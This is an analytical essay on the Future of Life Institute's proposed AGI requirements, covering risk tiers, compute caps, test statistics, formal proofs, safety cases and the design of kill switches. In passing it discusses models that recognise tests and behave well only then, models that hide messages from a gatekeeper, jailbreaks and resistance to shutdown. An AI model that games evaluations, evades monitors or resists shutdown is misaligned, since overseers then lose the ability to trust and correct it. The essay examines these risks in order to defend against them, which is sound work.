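# Required specifications for deploying AGI: cybersecurity, controllability, a non-removable kill switch and robustness to malicious use

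## Where the four requirements come from and what they demand

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a computer system that could do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Several large companies are trying to build one. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) proposes that, before anyone deploys such a system, governments require a mathematical proof that it meets a list of specifications. Public authorities must certify the proof. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, named four specifications: cybersecurity, controllability, a non-removable kill switch and robustness to malicious use. The proposal introduces the list with the word "including", so regulators could add to it.

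### Weights, inference and agents

A current AI model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The output depends on the model's weights, which are numbers, and the largest models have trillions of them. An algorithm, not a programmer, sets the weights during training. It scores the model's outputs, works out which small changes to the weights would raise the score, makes those changes and repeats the cycle a huge number of times. The resulting model can surprise the people who trained it. In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, Anthony Aguirre (2023), a physicist and co-founder of the institute, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4, which picked up many abilities that its trainers had neither intended nor predicted as it learned to generate text.

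Inference means running a trained model. Engineers measure both training and inference in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication.

Weights are also a file, so anyone who has a copy and enough hardware can run the model, retrain it and ignore whatever conditions its developer set. Many leading companies therefore keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Developers of open-weight models publish theirs. Aguirre writes that people can then remove most of the safety measures, and generally do.

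An AI agent keeps working toward a goal instead of waiting for a new question after each answer, as a chatbot does. Software around the model gives the model a goal, lets it use tools such as web search, and feeds the results back so it can choose the next step. This repeats until the agent finishes or gives up. Agents differ in how much they do between human checks, which is the first thing the institute grades.

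### Three properties and five tiers

The institute suggests reading AGI as "autonomous general intelligence" and tests a system for each of the three parts.

- **Autonomy** is strong if the system can perform many-step tasks, or take complex actions in the real world, without significant human oversight. Self-driving cars and trading bots pass. GPT-4 does not.
- **Generality** is strong if the system has a wide scope, does things nobody specifically trained it to do and has a significant ability to learn new tasks. GPT-4 passes; AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, does not.
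- **Intelligence** is strong if the system matches human experts at the tasks it does best and, for a general model, across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold passes, and so does o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had recently announced. GPT-4 does not.

A system's tier, from 0 to 3, is the number of properties in which it is strong. The proposal defines AGI as a system that is strong in all three at once, and the four specifications apply only to tier 3. Tier 4 depends instead on the amount of computation.

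| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Safety audits by national authorities |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with the developer's national authority | Official approval of a company assessment that keeps the risk of major harm below an authorised level |
| 3 | Strong in all three (AGI) | That authority's approval of a safety and security plan | Official certification of a formal proof that the system meets the required specifications |
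| 4 | Over 10^27 FLOP for training, or over 10^20 FLOP per second for inference | Ban, until countries agree to lift the cap | The same ban |

The Future of Life Institute counts how many of the three properties a system has because it argues that the danger comes from their combination. A system with all three could think and act across roughly the same range as a person, but faster, with more memory and in as many copies as the hardware allows. This argument seems right for the risk of losing control of a system. It fits misuse less well, since a malicious user can do great damage with a narrow tool. Aguirre concedes this in a footnote, where he says an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive.

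### From audit to proof

The evidence gets harder to produce with each tier. In tier 1, government auditors attack the system as an adversary would, both from outside and with access to its internals, and judge what they find. The institute calls this a qualitative guarantee, which amounts to a statement that competent people looked for serious faults and were satisfied.

In tier 2 the burden shifts to the company, which has to quantify the risk of major harm and persuade the authorities that it is low enough. The institute cites two precedents: nuclear power, where it says US regulators want the annual risk of a meltdown below one in a million, and medicines, where regulators want side effects quantified. It sets no such figure for AI and does not define major harm, so how strict tier 2 is depends almost entirely on the authorities.

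Tier 3 calls for formal verification, a machine-checkable proof that the system meets its specification under stated assumptions. An assessment that bounds a risk at one in a million still allows for the bad outcome, whereas a valid proof rules it out as long as the assumptions hold. The institute says the proof must cover controllability, including that the system will never resist being turned off. It does not expect anyone to prove such things about today's neural networks, but it hopes AI will soon be able to write ordinary code that does the same work and comes with proofs. Aguirre estimated that in 2025 people could do this only for quite short programs and simple properties.

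National authorities must certify an AGI "wherever the system can be used". A developer deals with only one government before training, but before deployment it needs the consent of every country where people could use the product, or a reliable way to keep it out of countries that don't consent. The developer of an open-weight AGI can't keep it out of any country, because published weights can be run anywhere, so it would need every authority in the world to agree.

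There is a gap between the two columns of the table. A tier 3 developer may train its system once its plan is approved and provide the proof later, so the finished weights could be stolen before anyone has shown that the system is controllable. The institute also leaves open whether using a system only within the company counts as deployment. Aguirre writes that it is dangerous to build a system first and decide later whether it is deeply unsafe, because by then the pressure to use it will be enormous.

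### The cap above the four specifications

Tier 4 prohibits any system trained with more than 10^27 FLOP or run at more than 10^20 FLOP per second, however good its proof, until countries agree to raise the cap. The four specifications therefore apply only to AGI that developers manage to build and run below both limits.

The estimates that Aguirre collected, largely from the research group Epoch AI, put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and he gives a range of 10^25 to 10^26 for the GPT, Claude and Gemini models of the time. In March 2025 the cap was therefore fifty times GPT-4's figure and, by his account, above every system anyone had trained. But those figures are a year and a half old. In the essay's 2024 version, he reports that the largest training run had grown by a factor of 100 million in ten years, or tenfold every fifteen months. Had that pace continued from 10^26 in early 2025,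 someone would have reached the cap around the spring of 2026. This is an extrapolation, but it suggests that if a government adopted the proposal today, the newest models might already be at or over the cap. The law would then forbid those models, and the four specifications would never apply to them.

The answer also depends on what counts as training compute. Under the accounting rules in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, the total includes data preparation, later fine-tuning and, for a small model that learned from a large one's outputs, the large model's training. It excludes discarded trial models. A small model could therefore exceed the cap because of the compute used to train the large one. The institute's own table has the same numbers but no accounting rules.

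The inference limit is harder to interpret because the institute does not say whether it applies to one system working intensively on one problem or to everything a company runs to serve its millions of customers. Aguirre reckons that about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips supply 10^18 FLOP per second, so the cap corresponds to about 100,000 of them. That is generous for a single problem, but it could restrict an ordinary commercial service. The number also does not correspond to any known threshold of danger. The 2024 version of Aguirre's essay used example limits of 10^26 FLOP for training and 10^16 FLOP per second for inference. A year later, the training limit had risen tenfold and the inference limit ten-thousandfold. Reasoning models had arrived in between, and Aguirre roughly estimated that o3 needed 10^20 FLOP per second to solve abstract puzzles at human speed.

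### Does a present-day agent count as AGI?

A user can ask an ordinary commercial agent of 2026 to find out why a program is slow and fix it. The agent reads the files, searches the web, writes and runs code, and reports back an hour later, without anyone approving the steps in between.

Generality is the easiest condition to meet. GPT-4 passes the institute's test, so an agent built on a more capable successor almost certainly would too. Such an agent's weights usually stay fixed while it works, as GPT-4's did, so the objection that it does not really learn would apply equally to GPT-4.

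The agent also passes the autonomy test, because an hour of unsupervised work on a program is a many-step task. A vendor would have a weak case for claiming that its product is under significant oversight because it asks permission before doing anything important. The test concerns what the system can do, and a permission prompt is a setting. Aguirre's version of the test rules out this argument by including systems that someone can *easily make* autonomous. But wrapping a language model in agent software is easy, so on Aguirre's wording o3 itself looks like a tier 3 system, although the institute places it in tier 2.

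Intelligence is the most open to argument. The institute counted o3 as strong because of its results on reasoning puzzles and doctoral-level science questions, and by that standard an agent built on a newer model passes easily. But an expert's job differs from a series of exam questions. Aguirre points out that a worker who must get twenty steps right in a row needs to be about 97% reliable on each step to succeed half the time. The institute does not specify how broad a "broad range of tasks" has to be, or whether the comparison is with an expert's test scores or with the work an expert does in a week.

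Under a literal reading of the table, then, this agent probably counts as an AGI. The surrounding text describes a much more capable machine, one that could fully replace human beings. Aguirre reserves "full" AGI for a system that autonomously does roughly all human intellectual work at or beyond expert level, and he knew of no example in 2025. If a legislature copied the table word for word, the literal reading would apply, and companies would have to withdraw products now on sale until they had a proof. If AGI meant the more capable machine, the requirement might not apply to anyone yet.

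### How the list took shape

The list is older than the 2025 standards. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy* (2023), written for the first international summit on AI safety, has the same four requirements plus alignment with human values. A single international agency was to certify the proof, with the UN Security Council standing in until the agency existed. Training above 10^27 FLOP triggered the demand for proof, whereas the later version has a ban instead. The 2023 text also specifies, as the 2025 one does not, that the kill switch must let the appropriate authorities safely terminate a system "and any copies". The institute did not explain in the later document why it dropped alignment. Perhaps it judged that nobody could write human values down as a specification, whereas "never resists being turned off" at least looks possible to state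 exactly.

Aguirre explains the reasoning behind the tiers at length in his essay, which he rewrote as *Keep the Future Human* and published in March 2025, a month after the standards. He presents it as his own view, compatible with the institute's. The essay centres on what it would mean for a system to be under guaranteed human control. People must be deeply involved in what the system does and must not hand it the key decisions. To the extent that it acts alone, guarantees must limit what it can do. Aguirre defines a guarantee as a numerical probability of some event, together with a reason to believe the number. Ideally the guarantee is a proof, in which case the probability of failure is zero or very near it.

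That account explains the main difference between the two tables. Their triggers and caps are almost identical, but Keep the Future Human requires the developer of a tier 3 system to submit a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, which must guarantee bounded risk and cover all five of the original specifications. Aguirre's list is longer than the Future of Life Institute's, but the evidence he asks for is easier to produce. A company with excellent engineering data and no mathematical proof might satisfy him but could not satisfy the institute. Neither expects a developer to apply soon. The institute writes that "we have no idea how to control" AGI, and Aguirre wants full AGI ruled out for now. In practice, tier 3 systems would be banned unless a developer produced a sufficiently good proof.

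Cybersecurity is meant to stop thieves, or the system itself, from taking the weights or gaining control of the machines that run them. Controllability is meant to stop the system from pursuing goals that its operators cannot correct. The kill switch is meant to stop harm already under way, and robustness to malicious use is meant to stop people with ordinary access from using the system as a weapon. Each requirement depends on the others, because a thief who copies the weights can run the system beyond the reach of the kill switch and train away its refusals, and the switch fails if the system can resist it.

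## What counts as a guarantee: testing, risk estimates and proof

The Future of Life Institute asks for qualitative, quantitative and formal guarantees in tiers 1 to 3, and these support different conclusions. Auditors can show that a system is dangerous by finding a serious fault, but if they find none, they have shown only that this group of auditors couldn't find one in the time they had.

According to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), testing is widely used but gives no formal guarantees, and statistical methods give only probabilistic guarantees. Formal verification does give formal guarantees, but it works poorly on large systems and on properties that have no mathematical form.

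### How much a clean test record shows

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and one use has no effect on the next. The chance of n clean trials is then (1 − p)^n. By convention, testers rule out any value of p that makes this chance less than 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. After a thousand clean trials, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. To show that it is below one in a million, they need about three million clean trials, or about 4.7 million trials in all if one fails.

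The 95% confidence level is a property of the testing method. If the true failure rate were one in a million or worse, at most one test campaign in twenty would complete three million trials without a failure.

Test results are easy to overstate. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver having to step in, and concludes that its failure rate is "probably" below one per million miles. But a car that fails once per million miles on average would still have a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure. For 95% confidence, the car has to drive about three million miles without one.

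A developer can run three million chatbot conversations automatically, but something must then judge every answer. If the judge misses half the failures, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles. Rare physical events are harder to test. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) lists their rarity as one of three main obstacles, because it pushes developers towards simulations that differ from the real world.

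The unit of risk also matters, because a system that performs ten million tasks a day with a failure rate of one in a million per task fails ten times a day on average. The institute's nuclear comparison uses risk per year. To show by testing alone that the annual risk of a disaster is below one in a million, a developer would need about three million years of operation without a disaster. Running many copies in parallel reduces the time needed, but the copies share the same weights and may all fail under the same unusual conditions, so their trials aren't really independent.

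### When the trials are not a fair sample

The 3/n rule works only if the trials resemble later use, and attackers make sure they don't. Suppose one prompt in a billion makes a model give serious help with a weapon. Three million random test prompts have about a 0.3% chance of including one that works. But an attacker searches for one by trying variations on whatever came closest, and once he finds it, he can reuse it and share it. The model then fails almost every time he uses that prompt, a failure rate that couldn't be predicted from three million clean trials.

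OpenAI had its chatbot evaluated over several months, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that users found ways around its safety measures within a day of release. The time and skill needed to break a safeguard are a more useful measure of how well it withstands attack. By that measure safeguards have improved, though they are still nowhere near a one-in-a-million risk. Computer Weekly reported in *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* that the UK's AI Security Institute found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. It also reported that the time testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, an input that defeats a model's safety rules across the board, rose from minutes to several hours over successive models.

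If a model can recognise tests and behaves well whenever it does, clean trials show only how it behaves in tests. Suppose a model recognises 99% of its tests and would misbehave, at some rate, only when it takes the situation for real use. Of three million clean trials, only 30,000 then provide evidence about that rate, and the upper limit on it rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. The tester doesn't know what share of tests the model recognises, so he can't make this correction. If the model recognises every test, no number of trials is enough. Dalrymple and colleagues regard this as a basic weakness of all empirical evaluation, because it assumes that test inputs are sufficiently like real ones.

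Conditions also change without anyone intending it. Human drivers may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to them, and the cars' old safety record would then come from driving conditions that no longer exist. Retraining has a similar effect, because a model with new weights is strictly a new system with no safety record.

### Risk estimates built from parts

Engineers can't watch a nuclear reactor for three million years, so they estimate risks as small as one in a million by measuring the parts of a system and combining the results. They often use a fault tree, a diagram showing which combinations of component failures would cause a disaster. If two safeguards each miss one attack in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both miss the same attack once in a million. Supporting each one-in-1,000 figure takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, so the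 combined estimate needs roughly 6,000 trials instead of the three million needed to test it directly.

The saving depends entirely on the filters failing independently. Two filters that one company trained on similar data will probably miss similar attacks. If a shared blind spot lets through one attack in 10,000, the pair fails a hundred times as often as calculated.

A theory of why things fail can improve on both counting and combining. Dalrymple and colleagues write that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper understanding of engineering later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. Nobody yet has a theory of how neural networks behave on unfamiliar inputs, but Dalrymple and colleagues hope for one that would let developers extrapolate from tests in the same way.

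### Proof-carrying code and hardware that checks it

A formal proof is a string of symbols in which every line follows from earlier lines by fixed rules. Finding one can be very hard, because the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with their length, but checking one is easy. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) base their proposal in *Provably Safe Systems* on this difference. Their example is Metamath, a formal language for mathematics whose proof checker is just 300 lines of Python. An untrusted AI can therefore search for the proof, because a false proof will fail the check. Max Tegmark, a physicist, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which cites the paper in support of tier 3.

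The proposal works as follows:

1. People write the specification, with help from AI. One example is that nobody can gain access to a certain computer without valid credentials.
2. An AI writes a program together with a proof that the program meets the specification. The two travel together as proof-carrying code, an idea that George Necula introduced in the 1990s for more modest properties, such as a program never confusing one type of data with another.
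3. A small checker verifies the proof. AI may write the program and the proof, but never the checker.
4. Provably compliant hardware, a chip designed so that it can run only code that passes the check, refuses everything else.

Under this scheme, a regulator has to trust the specification, the checker and the chip, but not the company, the user or the AI.

The program in step 2 would generally not be a neural network, because Tegmark and Omohundro think the inner workings of language models are too messy to verify. They want AI to discover an algorithm by training a network and then rewrite that algorithm as ordinary code. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a small demonstration. An automated tool examined a network that had learned to add numbers, and produced Python code that did the same thing. His team then used a verification language called Dafny to prove that the code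 adds any two numbers correctly, including numbers absent from the training data. Testing could not have established this, because there are infinitely many pairs of numbers.

Tegmark and Omohundro go further and call this the only path to controllable AGI. They appeal to Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Computers have finitely many states, so if no proof of safety exists, there must be some way to violate safety, and a powerful enough adversary may find it. The logic is sound, but it concerns proofs that exist, and a regulator can only examine proofs that somebody has found. Chess is finite too, so there is a proof either that White can force a win from the opening position or that White cannot, but nobody knows which. Similarly, an AI system could be perfectly safe even if nobody ever proves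 it, so the lack of a known proof is weak evidence about whether it is safe.

### A guarantee for a water tank

Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, describe a broader family of methods that they call guaranteed safe AI. Each method has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model.

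For example, an AI might run the pump for a 100-litre water tank. The specification is that the tank never holds more than 100 litres. The assumptions in the world model are that the pump adds at most 2 litres per second, no other water gets in, the level sensor is off by at most 1 litre, and the pump stops at once on command. A few lines of ordinary code between the AI and the pump read the sensor every second. If the reading is 95 litres or less, the code passes on whatever the AI requests. If the reading is higher, the code switches the pump off until the next reading.

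The proof has two cases. When the reading is 95 or less, the tank holds at most 96 litres, and a second later it holds at most 98. When the reading is higher, the pump is off and the level cannot rise. So a tank that starts at or below 100 litres never exceeds 100, whatever the AI requests. The proof doesn't depend on how the neural network behaves, so it holds even if the network is incompetent or hostile.

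Everything else is an assumption and could be wrong. The sensor may stick, somebody may leave a hose running into the tank, or the chip running the code may be faulty. The specification may also leave something out. For example, the AI can let the tank run dry because nobody prohibited that.

According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. In the tank example, each step is one second. If ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability of no overflow is about 92% over a day and practically zero over a year. These are lower limits, so the actual probabilities may be much higher. But guaranteeing an annual overflow risk of at most one in a million would require an ε of about 3 in 100 trillion.

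The value of ε comes mostly from measuring pumps and sensors, so the 3/n rule applies again. It works much better here, because a pump doesn't behave differently when an engineer is watching, and engineers can test thousands of identical ones. Probably the best argument for the approach is that the proof takes the AI out of the statistics and leaves components for which statistics work reasonably well.

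The world model, specification and verifier can each vary in rigour. The least rigorous world models leave their assumptions implicit in the training data. Causal models fully audited by human experts are more rigorous, and models proven consistent with the laws of physics are more rigorous still. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to a complete formal statement of everything people might want. A verifier may produce a full proof, a proven limit on the probability of failure, or an estimate that improves with more computation. The framework therefore spans both of the institute's upper grades, and the institute cites it for tier 2, where a quantitative risk estimate is enough.

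### Does the proof reach the world?

The gap between model and world is manageable for a tank, but Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that it is not manageable for the threats people worry about most. He gives the example of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to establish that the software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for around 20% of the failure risk, so perfect software would leave about 80% of it in place. He adds that nobody has proved that a drone cannot crash or that a self-driving car cannot hurt anyone, although such proofs would be worth a fortune.

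Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the framework, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be entirely reliable and may be all the proof needs. A model that allows for everything the real system could do, and perhaps some things it couldn't, is called a sound over-approximation. The tank's model is one, because it assumes an upper limit on the pump's flow rather than predicting the flow itself.

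Ammann also wants monitors that compare the world with the model while the system runs, and a simple backup controller that takes over when the two diverge. The verifier then only has to show that the backup could still rescue the situation over the next couple of steps, which is far easier than proving safety for years ahead. A critic who attended the workshop where the framework took shape replied that monitoring would be pointless if anyone really believed in the guarantee. That seems unfair, since inspecting bridges doesn't make structural calculations worthless, and a guarantee with stated assumptions gives engineers a list of things to monitor.

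However, over-approximation makes a specification harder to verify, especially when people are part of the system. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a model can include a whole set of possible human behaviours instead of predicting what a person will do. The verifier must then show that the specification holds for every behaviour in the set. But a reader could do almost anything with a chatbot's answer. If the model allows for all of that, nearly every answer might lead to harm, so the verifier will approve almost none. If some behaviours are left out, somebody has to justify leaving them out. Another commenter asked Ammann how to construct a sound over-approximation of human psychology, which is the question advocates most need to answer.

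In the discussion of Dickson's essay, Omohundro argued that physics already has a complete formal account of everything in ordinary experience, and that engineering disciplines have begun to translate their models into proof software. Even if this is true, having the equations doesn't mean we can solve them. Dickson mentions a 2022 simulation of one very simple cell that covered 20 minutes of simulated time. The human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them more complicated.

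Dickson also says that advocates promise failure rates of 0%, which Ammann calls a false choice between certainty and mere estimates. She is right about the framework, which explicitly allows for proven limits on probability. But the Future of Life Institute's tier 3 requires formal verification that the system meets its specifications, so Dickson's objection applies more strongly to the institute's proposal than to the paper he was criticising. Tegmark is less strict in his own talk, where he would outlaw AGI that lacks provable or "at least" quantitative safety bounds.

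A correct proof about a correct model is useful only if it describes the machine actually in use. Dickson points out that a customer who receives a proof about a DNA synthesiser can't easily confirm that the machine on his bench, including all its circuits, matches the one in the proof. He can't inspect a chatbot on a distant server at all. Remote attestation, a cryptographic report by which a device proves what software it is running, could partly solve this problem, but the customer would then have to trust the device that produces the report.

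### Writing down what "harm" means

A verifier can check only the requirements that someone has managed to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of requiring that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on facts about the person who receives it, so the specification needs a very detailed world model. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it *believes* to be harmful, but then the verifier needs a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

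The usual solution is to choose a narrower property that can be stated exactly. Tegmark and Omohundro suggested that DNA synthesisers should not operate without a proof of safety, and Dickson took this to require simulating human bodies over several years. One of his commenters objected that the actual proposal was to check narrower questions, such as whether a machine can produce certain known pathogens. That property is much easier to specify, but checking it gives no protection against pathogens that aren't on the list, and a very capable AI makes those more worrying.

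Another commenter noted that a programmer can prove that software behaves as specified, and therefore that it withstands many kinds of attack. To prove that the software will not harm some other system, the programmer would have to describe all the ways in which every other system can break, including through undiscovered bugs. Of the institute's four requirements, cybersecurity is mostly the easier kind to prove, since it concerns the protected system itself, while robustness to malicious use is harder because the harm happens in the outside world.

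A proof may cover less than it seems to, even when the requirement is easy to specify. Tegmark and Omohundro consider it quite easy to specify that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials, but a system proven to meet that specification could still let in a thief with a stolen password.

### Networks too large to verify

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing program, argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that model weights are "completely intractable to reason about". Even a small model with a few billion weights is far larger than anything verification tools can usefully handle. He says the tools also cannot simplify the problem by treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact, because rounding errors cause real failures.

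The seL4 kernel gives a sense of how far formal proof is from covering a language model. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls what other programs may do with the hardware. seL4 is a very small one, with roughly 9,000 lines of code, yet its developers reported in 2009 that the proof had taken about twenty person-years. Lines of code and weights aren't the same unit, but comparing their numbers probably understates how much harder a network would be to verify. This is because someone wrote each line of seL4 for a reason he could explain, while nobody can give such a reason for a typical weight in a language model.

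One of two ways around the problem is to replace the network with verified code, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose. They expect no loss of performance, because they think a network's advantage lies in learning an algorithm, which ordinary code can then run just as well. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software can compete at the tasks machine learning does best. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) classes the method as capability reduction, as long as only part of what the network knows makes it into the code. The demonstration with addition doesn't settle the matter, because people already knew a short program for addition, while nobody knows whether there is a manageable one for writing a good legal brief.

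Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an AI may need to reach AGI level before it can turn all its own knowledge into code, which would be too late for a method of making AGI safe. They hope a second AI could extract the knowledge from the first one's weights. Dickson doubts that AI will help enough before superintelligence, because the hard part is modelling the world, which decades of work by human experts have not been enough to do.

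The other way is to verify only the network's outputs, as the tank's controller does. This kind of check is often called a gatekeeper. An AI could hide messages in its choice among several acceptable answers, so Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is both correct and unique. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. This could work for a scheduling problem with a single best solution, but it is hard to see how it would work for an assistant that answers emails, since an email usually has many acceptable replies.

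There may also be limits that more computing power can't remove. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that any fixed, sound verification system has limited descriptive capacity, and that individual cases can contain more information than it can handle. An older argument of this kind rests on the fact that no program can decide whether every other program will stop. Omohundro's answer to it also applies here: engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems if they design systems to be verifiable. This is a good answer for new software, but it is little help to a company that has already trained a network and wants to sell it.

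### Where the tools stand in 2025 and 2026

AI has become much better at finding proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro report that OpenAI's system proved 56.5% of a collection of Metamath theorems in 2020 and that one from Meta reached 82.6% two years later. Omohundro later wrote that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026.

The same tools now work on software in daily use. In a four-week project, Google DeepMind used a system called AlphaProof Code to verify some of the cryptographic guarantees of Signal, the encrypted messaging protocol, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, which relays a report by Ars Technica. The researchers found no new flaws. When they ran the system on older versions with known flaws, it identified them and showed that the proof could not be completed. The project left out most of the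 Signal app, drew on earlier verification work by the Signal Foundation and relied on people at key stages. Even allowing for the different scope, four weeks is very short compared with the twenty person-years spent on seL4.

Progress on the networks themselves is harder to find, and in 2025 the NSF workshop still described the scaling problem as serious. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, instead recommends formal verification for the infrastructure around AI systems. It expects coding agents to lower the cost of verification, and says that verification could secure substantial parts of the infrastructure but not eliminate all risks.

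Safeguarded AI, the largest public test of these ideas, has moved the same way. It is a programme of the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), with £59 million in funding. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, April 2025) describes nine teams working on quantitative guarantees for particular uses. One of the Oxford projects aims to use AI to coordinate millions of car batteries, heat pumps and other devices on Britain's power grid. Grid operators have so far refused to allow this because it lacks safety guarantees.

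In November of that year the programme cancelled its plan to fund a team that would build specialised AI for the gatekeeper. David Dalrymple, its director at the time, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every recent frontier model had exceeded his expectations, so he thought ordinary commercial models would soon have most of the necessary skills. He also saw an advantage in training models on proofs. A model can learn to pass tests without solving the problem, but a proof checker requires correctness in every case, so it is much harder to game.

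Ammann now runs the programme, and her thesis *Safeguarded AI* (2026) records a larger retreat. The programme originally aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable gatekeepers. She now considers a timely international consensus less likely, which is awkward for the institute's proposal because tier 3 assumes much the same kind of agreement. The programme has moved £18 million from training AI models to building proof tools, which it will apply to cybersecurity first. Ammann gives the speed of AI progress and the state of international politics as the reasons for the retreat, so it isn't evidence that the mathematics failed.

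She also writes that as machines produce more of the proofs, trust depends more on the specifications and the assumptions around them. AI agents may quickly produce a long, flawless proof, but someone still has to notice that the specification omits the case where the tank runs dry.

### Safety cases

When nobody can prove the whole claim, a developer can still explain in a safety case why they believe it, which is what Aguirre asks for in tier 3. The developer starts with one main claim, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They divide it into smaller claims that together support it, and continue until each rests on evidence or a stated assumption. Dalrymple and colleagues want safety cases to include numbers, which may come from theory, experiment or both.

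To support the claim that the AI coordinating devices on the power grid will not cause a blackout, the developer might prove that a gatekeeper never lets the AI switch more than a certain amount of demand at once. Engineers would measure the grid to confirm that it can absorb a change of that size, and would test the backup controller a few thousand times. Inspectors would confirm that the installed software is the version in the proof. The proof covers only one branch of the argument, but it establishes a limit on what the AI can do under any circumstances, which is what testing is least suited to establish.

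This suits AI systems better than a demand for proof alone, because nearly every claim about them has parts that nobody can formalise. It also lets a regulator see where the argument is weak. If the claim that a model won't deceive its operators rests on tests that the model may have recognised as tests, the developer needs different evidence for that part of the argument, or a gatekeeper that keeps the public safe even if the model is deceptive.

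The weakness of this argument is that people have to judge whether its parts support the conclusion. The developer writes it and wants it to succeed, and a proof checker can't detect that part of it is missing. Reviewers have to find such gaps themselves, so they need enough access to the system and enough independence from the company to reject the argument.

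## What a kill switch for an AI system has to do

A safety case for a kill switch has to begin with a claim about what the switch stops. The Future of Life Institute did not specify this in its 2025 standards. An engineer could take "the system" to mean one running program, the service a company sells, or every copy of the weights, and would build a different switch for each.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Samsung and others made voluntary commitments that included a kill switch, according to CNET's *AI 'Kill Switch' Promised by Tech Heavyweights*. The Indian Express' *AI kill switch* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the BBC in September 2026 that most AI labs have ways of pulling the plug on their systems. The phrase "pulling the plug" could describe very different actions.

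### From throttling to deletion

Suppose a company sells access to a model, and a travel agency uses the model to run agents that book flights. The company could stop one agent, stop all of the agency's agents, block the model from making payments, or shut down the service for every customer. It could also halt the training of the next version or destroy the model's weights. The table lists these actions roughly by severity.

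| Action | What stops | What carries on | Is it reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttle the model | Part of its work, through limits on requests or chips | The rest, more slowly | Yes, at once |
| Withdraw a capability | One function, such as payments | The model's other functions | Yes, at once |
| Suspend a user | One customer's access | Service to everyone else | Yes, at once |
| Stop a process | One agent or job | Other agents, and programs the agent has already started | Mostly, with some loss of unfinished work |
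| Suspend a deployment | Service to all users | Training, and copies outside the company's control | Yes, but dependent services need time to recover |
| Halt a training run | Further changes to the weights | Any version already in use | Yes, from the last saved copy |
| Lock the weights | All use of the copies the company holds | Copies held elsewhere | Yes, if the keyholders agree |
| Delete the weights | All future use, if every copy goes | Any copy that nobody found | No |

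The last column is only about the model. Restarting an agent doesn't bring back money it has already sent.

Throttling is easy to reverse, but it may achieve little. In August 2026, OpenAI moved Astra, an unreleased model, into more secure computing environments after early evidence that it might be dangerously good at hacking. Over the next week, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. But the power assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total and the total fell by only about 2%. That is acceptable if the danger is specific to Astra, but if the other models had the same fault, the restriction would mostly have moved the danger to them.

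According to Appwrite's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 access suspended*, Anthropic received a US government order on 12 June 2026 to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. After the government lifted the restrictions, Anthropic restored Fable 5 to its own products on 1 July, 19 days after the order, and promised to restore it on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as quickly as possible. This is good evidence that a large developer can withdraw a model worldwide and bring it back. It also suggests that a kill switch needs to be able to block specific groups of users, because a company that can't do this may have to block everyone.

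Locking the weights keeps them available to investigators and lets a company correct a mistake. Deleting them protects better against later theft or misuse, but only if the company finds every copy, and it can never be sure that none remains on a machine it doesn't know about.

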